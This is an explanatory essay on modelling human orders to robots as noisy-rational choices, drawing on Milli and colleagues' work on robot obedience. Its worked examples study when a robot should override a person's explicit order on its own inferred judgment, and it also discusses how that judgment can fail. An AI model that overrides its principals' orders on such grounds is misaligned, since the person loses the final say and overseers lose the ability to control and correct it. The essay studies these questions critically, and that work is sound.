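# Modeling human orders as noisy-rational choices of a preferred robot action

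## Orders as evidence about what a person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two orders, meaning instructions to take one particular action, given to a self-driving car. In the first case, a child riding in the car accidentally switches on the manual driving mode, and obeying would help nobody. In the second, the car's owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in the snow, and the car should give up control at once. Both orders tell the car to hand control to a human, so a rule that considers only the order cannot distinguish the two cases.

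Robots (in this literature, any autonomous systems) can handle orders in two broad ways. A robot that Milli and colleagues call blindly obedient carries out every order. The other kind uses the order as evidence about what the person wants, works out which action would serve those wants best, and takes that action, overriding the order if it calls for a different one.

The second approach is older than self-driving cars. In 1970 the programmer Warren Teitelman added a feature called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") to a version of the programming language Lisp. Teitelman writes in *History of Interlisp* that the idea came one night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled characters. He reasoned that any competent programmer looking on would have known what the typist meant, so the computer might as well correct the mistakes. When Lisp could not interpret a word, DWIM measured how closely it matched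 each word that would have made sense there. If the match was very close, as with a doubled letter, DWIM corrected the word automatically. Otherwise, it asked the user to approve the correction.

Teitelman concedes that some users reviled DWIM. According to the computing dictionary FOLDOC, this was because it was fitted to Teitelman's own typing errors and often mishandled other people's. In one story recorded there, a colleague at the research centre Xerox PARC typed "delete \*$" to delete old backup files. There were none, so DWIM reported that it was assuming the command was "delete \*", which means every file. DWIM changed only commands that the system could not carry out as typed. A robot that overrides orders can also reject ones it could carry out, so its behaviour depends heavily on its model of how a person's orders relate to what the person wants.

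### The noisy-rational formula

The usual model starts with a reward function, which gives the value of each action to the person in each situation. The person acts on it, and the robot has to infer it. To keep the inference manageable, researchers describe each action a by a list of measurable features, φ(a), and assume the person gives each feature a fixed weight. The reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(a), where θ is the list of weights (the reward parameters).

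Suppose a car can take a stretch of road slowly, at medium speed or fast. Compared with driving slowly, medium speed saves 4 minutes and adds 1 unit of risk, while driving fast saves 7 minutes and adds 3 units. A cautious passenger who puts a weight of 1 on each minute saved and −2 on each unit of risk values medium speed at 4 − 2 = 2, fast at 7 − 6 = 1 and slow at 0. If an action also affects what can happen later, its value has to include the rewards that follow, assuming the best actions come next. This total is called a Q-value. Milli and colleagues mostly study a simpler case in which each situation is independent of the last, so an action's value is just its immediate reward.

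A perfectly rational passenger would always order medium speed. The noisy-rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann-rational after the distribution in physics, allows for error. It gives the probability that the person orders action a as

P(a | θ) = exp(β × value of a) / Σ exp(β × value of b),

where the sum runs over every action b in the choice set, the options that the person is supposed to have chosen among. The number β is the rationality coefficient. For the cautious passenger the formula gives these probabilities:

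| β | Medium (worth 2) | Fast (worth 1) | Slow (worth 0) | Average shortfall from the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.007 |

At β = 0 the order is a random draw and carries no information. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. In between, cheap mistakes are common and costly ones rare, because the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. (The child in the car fits this badly, since a hand that slips onto a switch takes no account of what the switch does.)

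The coefficient β only multiplies the values, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A coefficient of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of reward, and coefficients from two experiments are comparable only if the experiments use the same reward scale.

### Where the formula comes from

There are several routes to the formula, and they don't all support the same reading of it.

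Under the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. If that holds, each option has a fixed positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of the available options. The axiom alone does not make strength an exponential function of value, but it becomes one if we also assume that the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the differences in value add up, and the exponential is the only well-behaved function that turns sums into products.

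The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the axiom is easy to doubt when two options are near-duplicates. In Luce's sense, the noisy-rational model satisfies this independence from other options exactly, but people may not. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead list it among the principles that the model violates.

Economists reached the same formula through random utility. In the version Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, described in a background paper from the Nobel Prize site (2018), each person picks the option with the highest utility. The analyst can predict part of that utility but cannot see the rest. If the unseen parts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities take exactly the form above. The coefficient β is then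 inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part, which is about 1.28/β in units of reward.

The two traditions disagree about the source of the randomness. According to the same background paper, psychologists treat choice itself as probabilistic, whereas McFadden treats it as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. An economist fitting travel data can leave that question open, but a robot deciding whether to override an order can't really do so. Correcting the unpredicted part of an order helps the person if that part is error, but harms them if it reflects something they care about that the robot cannot see. The formula is the same in both cases. Work on obedient robots treats the unpredicted part as error, since it measures the robot's success only by the predicted part of the reward.

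In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification closer to that purpose. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model such a person's choices as worth, on average, some amount ε less than the best option. Many probability distributions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, which assumes nothing further about the person and is the noisy-rational distribution. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a lower β. The last column of the table shows the correspondence for the three speeds. A person who did worse than chance would have a negative β.

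Jeon and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that satisficing and noisy rationality are equivalent. Simon's satisficer never accepts an option below the threshold, while theirs meets it only on average and will occasionally choose a terrible option. The match between the shortfall ε and the rationality coefficient β also holds for only one choice set at a time. If the options or the gaps in reward between them change, the same β produces a different shortfall, so a robot that uses one β across situations assumes something the derivation doesn't show.

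Cundy and Filan cite another derivation, by Ortega and Braun in 2013, in which deliberation takes effort. An agent that starts out indifferent between its options and can put only limited effort into investigating them does best by choosing according to the formula, where β represents the effort available. They also cite the formula's use to explain how people bet and look at adverts. This is some evidence that the formula describes human choice, though neither activity is much like giving orders to a machine.

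### From demonstrations to orders

The formula came into robotics through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Cundy and Filan note that early work did not discuss how the person produced the behavior and so implicitly took it to be optimal. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir dropped that assumption and made the probability of an expert's action proportional to exp(α × Q-value), where α expresses the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assumed that the expert tries to maximize reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. Assuming a fixed policy lets the observer multiply the probabilities of separate actions, but the assumption fails if the person tires, learns, or adapts to the robot.

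Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. For example, there may be three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. A model that chooses action by action splits evenly at each fork, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%, whereas a model that chooses among paths gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both versions to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the path version shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action version. The gain is small, and the two versions coincide for orders that concern one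 independent decision at a time.

Milli and colleagues took the noisy-rational formula, which had been used to model people's own actions, such as taxi drivers' driving, and applied it to orders. They model the person as choosing the robot's action itself, which is the defining assumption of this approach. The probability that a person orders the car to "drive fast" therefore depends on how good it would be for them if the car drove fast. The formula treats the car as certain to comply, so it doesn't account for the person thinking that the car might do something else.

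This assumption is reasonable for a person who has just met the robot. It is less reasonable for someone who has learned that the car tends to drive a little slower than ordered, and who therefore orders "fast" to get "medium". The robot would read that order as a sincere preference for driving fast. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning assumes a person who acts without awareness of the robot. They point to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework that treats the person and the robot as players in a shared game, as a way to relax the assumption.

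The model also ties each order to exactly one action, so it leaves out how the order is worded. It requires the robot to know the choice set, which people don't state. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get such an implicit set wrong and so infer worse rewards.

### Two conventions for the coefficient

Papers use opposite conventions for β. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the value by their coefficient, so a higher number means a more reliable person. Milli and colleagues instead divide by theirs, which physicists would call a temperature, so the person becomes more erratic as it rises. A reader who misses this difference will interpret results about reliability backwards.

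| Work | Probability of an option is proportional to | A perfectly reliable person has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramachandran and Amir | exp(α × value) | α → ∞ |
| Ziebart and colleagues | exp(value) | no separate coefficient; larger weights do the same work |
| Milli and colleagues | exp(value / β) | β → 0 |
| Cundy and Filan | exp(β × value) | β → ∞ |
| Jeon and colleagues | exp(β × value) | β → ∞ |

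From here on, β is always the multiplier, so a higher β means a more reliable person. The other convention uses the reciprocal, so the value of 2 that Milli and colleagues use in most of their simulations becomes 0.5 here.

### What the robot learns from an order

The formula runs from wants to orders, and the robot needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this:

P(θ | order) ∝ P(order | θ) × P(θ).

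The last term is the prior, the robot's belief about the person's weights before the order. The middle term is the likelihood, which the noisy-rational formula supplies. The posterior, the robot's belief after the order, is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the car considers only two types of passenger. One is the cautious passenger from before. The other is in a hurry and puts a weight of only −1 on each unit of risk, which makes slow speed worth 0, medium 3 and fast 4. Based on experience, the car assigns the cautious type a prior probability of 90%. The passenger then orders "fast". With β = 1, a cautious passenger gives that order 24.5% of the time and a hurried one 72.1% of the time. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.220 and 0.072, so the probability that the passenger is cautious falls to 75%. With β = 5, it would fall to 6%, because such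 a reliable passenger would hardly ever order "fast" by mistake. With β = 0, it would stay at 90%.

To turn this belief into an action, a posterior-mean robot averages the weights over its posterior and takes the action with the highest reward under that average. Because reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. Milli and colleagues used this to prove that no robot does better in their repeated setting, provided that the posterior-mean robot's model of the person is right. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a similar result for learning from demonstrations. In the example with β = 1, the average weight on risk is about −1.75. Medium speed is then worth 2.25 and fast 1.74, so the posterior-mean robot overrides the order and drives at medium speed.

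Computing a full posterior takes a lot of computation when there are many features and long sequences of decisions. It takes less to find the single set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. A maximum-likelihood robot acts on that estimate and ignores any prior. A hurried passenger would order "fast" with probability 72.1%, compared with 24.5% for the other type of passenger, so this robot concludes that the passenger is in a hurry and drives fast.

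## How one order leads the robot to obey or override

The car in the last example overrode its passenger at β = 1. An example with only two actions shows exactly how reliable a person has to be before a posterior-mean robot obeys.

Suppose the robot can do A or B. One action is worth 1 more to the person than the other, and before the order, the robot gives A a 20% chance of being the better one. The person knows which action is better and orders A.

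If A is better, the noisy-rational formula gives this order a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1). If B is better, the order is a mistake, and its probability is 1 / (e^β + 1). The first probability is e^β times the second, so by Bayes' rule the order multiplies the odds for A by e^β:

odds for A after the order = (0.2 / 0.8) × e^β.

With equal stakes, the robot does best by taking the action more likely to be better. It therefore obeys if the odds for A exceed 1, which requires e^β > 4, or β > ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

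| β | Chance that the person orders the better action | Posterior probability that A is better | Robot's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | B (override) |
| 1 | 73% | 0.40 | B (override) |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 | either |
| 2 | 88% | 0.65 | A (obey) |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.97 | A (obey) |

The second column helps explain the threshold. Without an order, the robot would do B and be right 80% of the time, so it obeys an order for A only if the person is right more often than that. At β = 1 the person is right 73% of the time, so the robot does B whatever they order. An order for A doubles the robot's estimated probability that A is better, but that isn't enough to change its action.

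In general, let p be the prior probability that the ordered action is better, and let d be the stake, meaning the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one. The robot obeys if

β > ln((1 − p) / p) / d.

The numerator is the log of the prior odds against the order, so the required β grows slowly as p falls. With a stake of 1, the required β is 2.94 when p is 5% and 4.60 when p is 1%. Doubling the stake halves the required β. If p is above one half, the required β is negative, and the robot carries out the order even if it thinks the person chooses at random, because it would have taken that action anyway.

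### The two limits

At β = 0 the order carries no information, so the robot acts on its prior, as if nobody had spoken.

At the other extreme, as β goes to infinity, one order is enough to make the robot obey. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) work out this limit for any number of candidate reward functions in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. The posterior probability goes to zero for every reward function under which another option beats the chosen one. The reward functions that make the choice uniquely best keep their relative prior probabilities, so the robot learns that it should obey but may still not know why the person wants A. Even if the robot starts out thinking that the odds against A are a million to one, a β of 13.8 is enough to overcome them.

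This works only if some reward function that the robot considers possible makes the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot which acts on an estimate of θ never carries out an order that fails this condition. In their example, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. Any weights that make the middle action better than one extreme make it worse than the other, so a robot that knows only these two features won't choose the middle action, however reliable it believes the person to be. The person may still have a good reason for the order that involves a third feature.

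Ghosal and colleagues also state that the robot becomes more confident as β rises. Their argument assumes a uniform prior. The claim fails when the prior leans against the order, because an order from a moderately reliable person can then leave the robot less certain than before. In the two-action example, the robot is 80% sure of B at β = 0, evenly split between A and B at β = 1.39, and 97% sure of A at β = 5.

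High confidence is a problem if the order was a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward function falls exponentially as β increases. At β = 5, the formula assigns a probability of only 0.7% to a mistaken order for A, so a robot that assumes this value will nearly always treat the mistake as a real preference. How much harm this does when the assumed β is wrong depends on how the robot estimates θ (see the section on estimation methods).

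### When a mistake would cost more

Now suppose A is still worth 1 more than B if it is the right action, but 3 less if it is the wrong one. The prior that A is right is still 20%. Without an order, the robot has even more reason to prefer B than before, since A offers an expected gain of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 against an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Even so, the robot will obey an order to choose A from a less reliable person than before.

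To see why, take β = 1. The case for obeying is the prior probability that A is better, times the chance that the person would then order A, times the gain: 0.2 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.146. The case against is the prior probability that B is better, times the chance of a mistaken order for A, times the loss. With equal stakes, this was 0.8 × 0.269 × 1 = 0.215, so the robot overrode the order. With the larger loss, the chance of a mistaken order is only 1 / (1 + e³), or 4.7%, under the formula. The case against falls to 0.8 × 0.047 × 3 = 0.114, so the robot obeys. The β at which it starts to obey drops from 1.39 to about 0.92.

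The loss has tripled, but the chance of a mistake has fallen by more than a factor of five. The model assumes that people are less likely to make mistakes that would cause larger losses, and this probability falls exponentially, so it eventually shrinks faster than the loss grows. At β = 1, the case against obeying is strongest when the loss is about 1.3 and then weakens towards zero. The robot obeys if the loss from a mistake would be less than about 0.48, overrides if it would be between 0.48 and 2.57, and obeys again if it would be larger. The robot can therefore be more willing to obey a potentially disastrous order than a moderately risky one.

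### Do people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake?

This behavior is reasonable if the person knows how much harm a mistake would do and takes more care when the harm would be greater. An experienced pilot knows that a needless steep dive is dangerous, so an order to dive suggests that the pilot has seen a reason for it.

Like Ortega and Braun's derivation, models of rational inattention assume that investigating the options takes effort, so a person investigates only as much as is worthwhile. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) measures this effort using Shannon information, a standard measure of how much an observation reduces uncertainty. It derives the noisy-rational formula with an additional weight on each option, which depends on how often the person chooses that option overall. In this model, a person examines the options more closely when the payoffs differ more.

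Chess players do something similar. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12 million online games, using a chess engine to estimate how much better a move the player could find in each position by searching deeply instead of shallowly. Players thought longer where deep search helped more, and stronger players showed this pattern more strongly. This supports the case of the attentive expert, although the finding is about thinking time, not how often players made costly mistakes.

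The specific exponential relationship has weaker support. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that laboratory subjects adjusted their attention in response to incentives, but not in the way that a cost proportional to Shannon information predicts.

More attention doesn't always prevent mistakes, either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people often get wrong, and offered bonuses of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a month's income for a typical participant. It raised response times by about 40%, but in five of the six tasks it made no statistically significant difference to the error rate. Even with the larger bonus, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

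The noisy-rational formula instead predicts that, if value rises in proportion to the bonus, a person who gets a two-way choice wrong 40% of the time for $1.30 should almost never get it wrong for $130. Enke and colleagues suggest that some of the problems were too complex for extra effort to help. Giving an order is often simpler, because the person just has to name what they want. But some orders also depend on difficult reasoning, and for those orders the results are strong evidence against assuming that high stakes make people reliable. A robot that makes this assumption can take a person's serious mistake as a sign that the action had no serious downside. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead.

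Slips fit the model even less well, because the person hasn't chosen the action at all. In May 2022, according to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion through an input error. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Under the noisy-rational formula, a mistake this expensive is almost impossible. A robot that assigned even a tiny prior probability to the trader wanting this sale would therefore conclude that the order was intentional.

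The child who switches on manual driving presents the same problem. Suppose manual driving is worth 1 more than autonomous driving if it is the right choice and 10 less if it is the wrong one. The car again starts with a 20% prior that manual driving is better and assumes β = 1. After the child hits the switch, the car assigns a 99.98% probability to manual driving being better. If the child hit one of two switches at random, the probability should have stayed at 20%.

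### Allowing for slips

One remedy is to add a fixed chance that the person's choice doesn't depend on value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They assumed that 10% of the answers were uniformly random, because human raters have a constant probability of error that "doesn't decay to 0" however large the difference in reward.

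The table applies the same 10% rate of random orders to the two-action example, with β = 1 and a gain of 1 if A is right. Including random orders lowers the case for obeying from 0.146 to 0.142.

| Loss if A is wrong | Case against obeying, no random orders | Robot's decision | Case against obeying, 10% random orders | Robot's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.088 | obey | 0.089 | obey |
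| 1 | 0.215 | override | 0.234 | override |
| 3 | 0.114 | obey | 0.222 | override |
| 10 | 0.0004 | obey | 0.400 | override |

When the model includes random orders, the chance of a mistaken order for A can't fall below 5%, so the robot no longer obeys the most dangerous orders. However high β is, a single order can multiply the odds for A by at most 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so one order is no longer enough to decide every case.

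The right error percentage is hard to know. Christiano and colleagues chose theirs for paid raters comparing clips of one or two seconds, and it would be far too low for a child near the controls. A robot that can recognize who gave the order could use a different percentage for each person. The basic model has only β, and lowering it enough to allow for slips would also make the robot give less weight to the person's deliberate orders.

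### Three causes of an override

An override can result from a low assumed β, a confident prior or the stakes. Start from the equal-stakes example with β = 2, where the robot obeys, and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Posterior probability that A is better | Robot's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | obey |
| Assumed β falls from 2 to 1 | 0.40 | override |
| Prior for A falls from 20% to 10% | 0.45 | override |
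| Stake falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.40 | override |

The robot does B after each of these changes, so its behavior alone doesn't show which change was made. Halving β and halving the stake even produce the same posterior.

How to correct a robot that overrides an order depends on why it did so. If the cause is a low β, the robot may be underestimating how rational the person is, and a record of their past decisions could help. If the cause is the prior, the override may be well founded, as when a car that has detected ice is told to speed up, or the prior may be badly chosen. If the cause is small stakes, a wrong override does little harm, though the person may find it irritating to be corrected on trifles.

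When the stakes are unequal, higher stakes do not consistently favor obeying or overriding. In the example with β = 1 and no random orders, the robot obeys when the possible loss is 0.25, overrides when it is 1, and obeys again when it is 3.

### Asking the person

The basic model gives the robot only two responses to an order. In practice it could also ask, "Are you sure?"

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, value a question by expected regret, which is how much an agent expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. At β = 1 with equal stakes, the robot does B but gives A a 40% chance of being better by 1, so a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.40. When a wrong A loses 3, the robot obeys and is 79% sure that it should, but the 21% chance of losing 3 makes a reliable answer worth 0.62. The robot gains more from asking when it would obey than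 when it would override, so it should not limit its questions to orders it would otherwise override.

A real answer may be wrong too. If the person answers with the same β = 1 and makes errors independently of the first order, the answer is worth only 0.14 with equal stakes and 0.38 with unequal ones. In the equal-stakes case, confirming the order multiplies the odds for A by e a second time. The posterior rises to 65%, and the robot obeys. (Longer series of orders, including conflicting ones, combine in the same way.)

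People seem to weigh similar considerations when they receive instructions. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 120 participants read scenarios such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask a clarifying question on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were about 20 points higher when the request had two possible meanings than when it had one. Ratings rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. But these participants were unsure what the speaker meant, and had no reason to suspect that the speaker had asked for the wrong thing.

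Whether the robot should ask also depends on the cost of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or first ask a human one question. If the diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The expected costs are equal at about 59%. A robot that uses its own confidence to decide when to ask benefits only if that confidence predicts its errors. For a robot following orders, confidence depends on the assumed β. In the equal-stakes example, raising β from 1 to 5 reduces the value of a reliable answer from 0.40 to 0.03, so a robot that overestimates the person's rationality will rarely consider a question worthwhile.

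The robot in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also asks for confirmation, but it has a different objective. It tries to preserve people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, rather than infer what they want, and it assumes that they make mistakes at a constant rate, however bad the mistake would be. In one example with a 10% error rate and a slight preference for achieving goals sooner, the robot acts after an order and one confirmation. A higher error rate can at first make more confirmations worthwhile, but eventually the person becomes too likely to reject a correct order by accident. This robot always obeys in the end, because otherwise the person could not achieve the goal at all. A robot that models orders as noisy-rational choices would keep overriding them if β were low enough.

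Both calculations treat errors in the confirmation as independent of the error in the original order. The Citigroup trader got a pop-up alert but could override it without scrolling down to read all the warnings. A confirmation given that way adds almost no evidence about what the person wants, and a robot that counted it as a second independent order would become more confident in the original mistake.

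## What a robot gains and gives up by overriding repeated orders

Someone who uses a household robot for a month may give it hundreds of orders. Milli and colleagues study what a robot can do with such a record of orders. In each round, the robot observes the situation, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot keeps the order as evidence for later rounds, whether or not it obeyed.

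The general version of this model is called a supervision POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant to its decision. Here the robot sees the state of the world but not θ, the person's reward parameters, which stay fixed. The model also specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The person's order depends only on the current state and θ, while the robot's action can depend on everything that has happened so far. The robot never observes the reward, so it can learn about θ only from the orders.

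In this model, an order changes only what the robot knows, and the person can't take control of the robot. Hadfield-Menell (2021) restates the model in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* and calls the person's actions purely informative for this reason.

Milli and colleagues prove their results for the simpler case in which each situation is independent of what came before. In that case, the robot has no reason to give up reward now to learn more later, because it will receive the same orders whatever it does. The simplification also removes lasting consequences, so a car that takes a wrong turn in one round starts the next as if it hadn't.

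### The autonomy advantage

Two quantities describe how the robot behaves in round n, when the person orders o_n. Obedience is the probability that the robot carries out the order:

O_n = P(robot's action = o_n).

The autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward compared with doing exactly as told:

Δ_n = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of o_n].

When the robot obeys, the difference is zero, so any advantage has to come from rounds in which it overrides the person. A robot with Δ_n > 0 must therefore have O_n < 1.

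Theorem 1 includes the earlier result that the posterior-mean robot, which maximizes φ(a)·E[θ | all orders so far], is optimal. It also states that Δ_n ≥ 0 in every round, which follows almost directly from the definition of an optimal policy. Obeying is always one of the robot's options, so a policy that maximizes expected reward can't have a lower expected reward than obeying. The theorem provides no evidence about whether real people's orders resemble the model.

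It also holds only if the robot's model is correct. The robot calculates the expectation from its prior and its assumptions about how people give orders, and if these are wrong, Δ_n can be negative. Milli and colleagues think some error is almost certain, and warn that the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret."

Even with a true model, the guarantee is an average over the people the robot might be serving. In the two-action example from the last section, the robot gives A a 20% chance of being better and assumes β = 1, so after a single order it does B whatever the person says. People who want B benefit, because a blindly obedient robot would do the wrong thing for them 27% of the time. People who want A do much worse until they have given more orders, because the robot never does A after the first one, while a blindly obedient robot would do it 73% of the time. The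 average advantage over blind obedience is still positive, as the theorem requires, at 0.8 × 0.269 − 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.069.

### Conflicting orders

Suppose the robot starts with no preference between actions A and B, and the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The person faces the same choice three times and orders A twice, then B.

Each order for A multiplies the odds that A is better by e^β, and the order for B divides them by e^β. After all three orders, the odds for A are e^β to 1, which is more than even for any positive β, so the robot overrides the latest order and does A. It is 62% confident that A is better at β = 0.5 and 88% confident at β = 2. A higher β means the robot assumes the person is more reliable, which makes it more confident that the latest order was the mistake.

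This complicates the natural idea that a robot obeys more when it thinks better of the person. Hadfield-Menell writes that a robot which assumes too high a β will be more obedient than it should be, and one that assumes too low a β will be too disobedient. That is true of a single order that goes against the prior. With several orders, a higher β gives more weight to all of them, including the old ones that disagree with the new one. The next table uses the same three orders, but the robot starts with a 20% prior on A:

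| Assumed β | First order: A | Second order: A | Third order: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | override (A is 40% likely to be better) | obey (65%) | obey (40%) |
| 2 | obey (65%) | obey (93%) | override (65%) |

Both robots obey two orders out of three. Raising β makes the robot obey the first order and override the third.

### What the robot gains in the long run

With equal stakes and no initial preference, the odds for A after any series of orders are e^(β(n_A − n_B)), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of orders for A and B. The robot therefore does whatever the person has ordered more often, and the assumed β affects only its confidence.

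A majority of many orders is more reliable than any one of them, so the robot gradually outperforms the person. The table shows the autonomy advantage at different points, for people whose true β matches the robot's assumption:

| β | Orders that are right | Advantage at order 1 | Order 3 | Order 11 | Order 51 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
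| 1 | 73% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The least reliable person could gain the most from a robot that overrides orders, because they make the most mistakes for it to correct. But their orders also contain the least information, so the robot takes longest to learn what they prefer. At the third order, the advantage of overriding is largest for the person of intermediate reliability.

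Early overrides are often wrong. At β = 1, the robot overrides the third order about 20% of the time, and 27% of those overrides replace a correct order with an incorrect action. On average, the robot still gains more than it loses by overriding.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about a robot that does what the person has ordered most often. If the orders are independent and the person orders the best option more often than any other, the robot's total expected loss, compared with always choosing the best option, stays below a fixed limit however long the robot operates. In the two-action example with β = 1, the total is about 1.8. A robot that always obeys the latest order loses 0.27 per round on average, so its expected loss passes 1.8 by the seventh round.

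Theorem 2 extends the long-run result to varying situations and any number of actions. It applies to any robot that acts on an estimate of θ, provided that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true θ as orders accumulate. As the number of rounds grows, the theorem gives

Δ_n − (maximum possible advantage) → 0 and O_n − P(the order is optimal) → 0.

The maximum possible advantage is the expected difference in reward between the best action and the one the person orders. Milli and colleagues prove the theorem by considering two cases. If the estimate is right, the robot takes the best action, so it obeys exactly when the order is optimal. The proof assumes that if several actions tie for best and the person ordered one of them, the robot picks that one. If the estimate is wrong, the robot may lose reward, but the possible loss is bounded and the probability of being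 wrong shrinks to zero.

The proof treats an estimate as right only if it equals θ exactly, which almost never happens when the weights can take any value. The conclusion doesn't usually need this much precision, because an estimate close to θ will nearly always pick out the same best action. A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only in the limit. Two robots can both reach the maximum advantage eventually, while one of them makes far worse mistakes on the way. (Theorem 4, which the next section covers, concerns the very first order.)

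Consistency also requires orders from which the robot can learn the relevant weights. If a car's routes never differ in noise, the car can't learn how much the passenger dislikes noise, however many orders about routes it receives. This does no harm until the car has to choose between a quiet road and a loud one.

### When full obedience is optimal

Theorem 3 states that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational.

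Suppose first that the person is perfectly rational and the robot knows it. This is the infinite-β limit from the last section, extended to many orders. Under every θ that the robot has not ruled out, the currently ordered action is at least as good as any alternative. The same holds under the average of those θ, so the robot obeys.

For the other direction, suppose obeying is optimal in every round, so the advantage is always zero. If the prior allows for the true θ, the posterior mean converges to θ, and by Theorem 2 the advantage approaches its maximum. The maximum must therefore approach zero, which means the person almost never gives a suboptimal order. Since the model assumes that the person's way of choosing doesn't change over time, they must have been rational all along.

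This second argument depends on an unlimited number of rounds. Over a few rounds, obeying every order can be optimal even if the person often makes mistakes. In the example with no initial preference, the robot obeys the first order at any positive β. If the second order is different, the evidence is evenly balanced and the robot loses nothing by obeying again. It can't gain anything from an override until the third order, so obeying both orders is optimal if it will receive only two.

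In the model, obedience counts only through the reward it produces, so the robot gives up nothing of value by overriding an order. Milli and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between autonomy advantage and obedience, which is real for someone who values obedience for another reason, such as a person who wants the final say even over their own mistakes, or a designer who doubts the robot's model.

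The model gives the person no way to have the final say, because repeating an order only adds evidence about which action they prefer. If the robot starts with a 1% prior on A and assumes β = 1, the person has to order A five times before the robot does it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a chain of command through which the user can overrule a machine's objection and make it carry out the order. In one of its examples, a vehicle refuses a command and the passenger then forces it to comply. A robot with this feature could still object when it expects an order to do harm, but the person would decide whether it carries out the order.

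### Simulations with ten actions

Milli and colleagues also simulated the repeated version of the model. At the start of each run, they drew ten reward parameters from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In every round, they drew ten new features for each of ten actions from the same distribution. The simulated person chose which action to order using the noisy-rational formula, with β = 0.5.

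An action's value is the sum of ten products, each of a weight and a feature. The values of the ten actions typically have a standard deviation of about 3, and the best action is worth on average 4.7 more than a random one. At β = 0.5, the person orders the best action roughly half the time. Hadfield-Menell reports the same simulation with the original paper's value of 2 but gives a formula that multiplies by β, so a reader who follows that formula will assume a coefficient four times too high.

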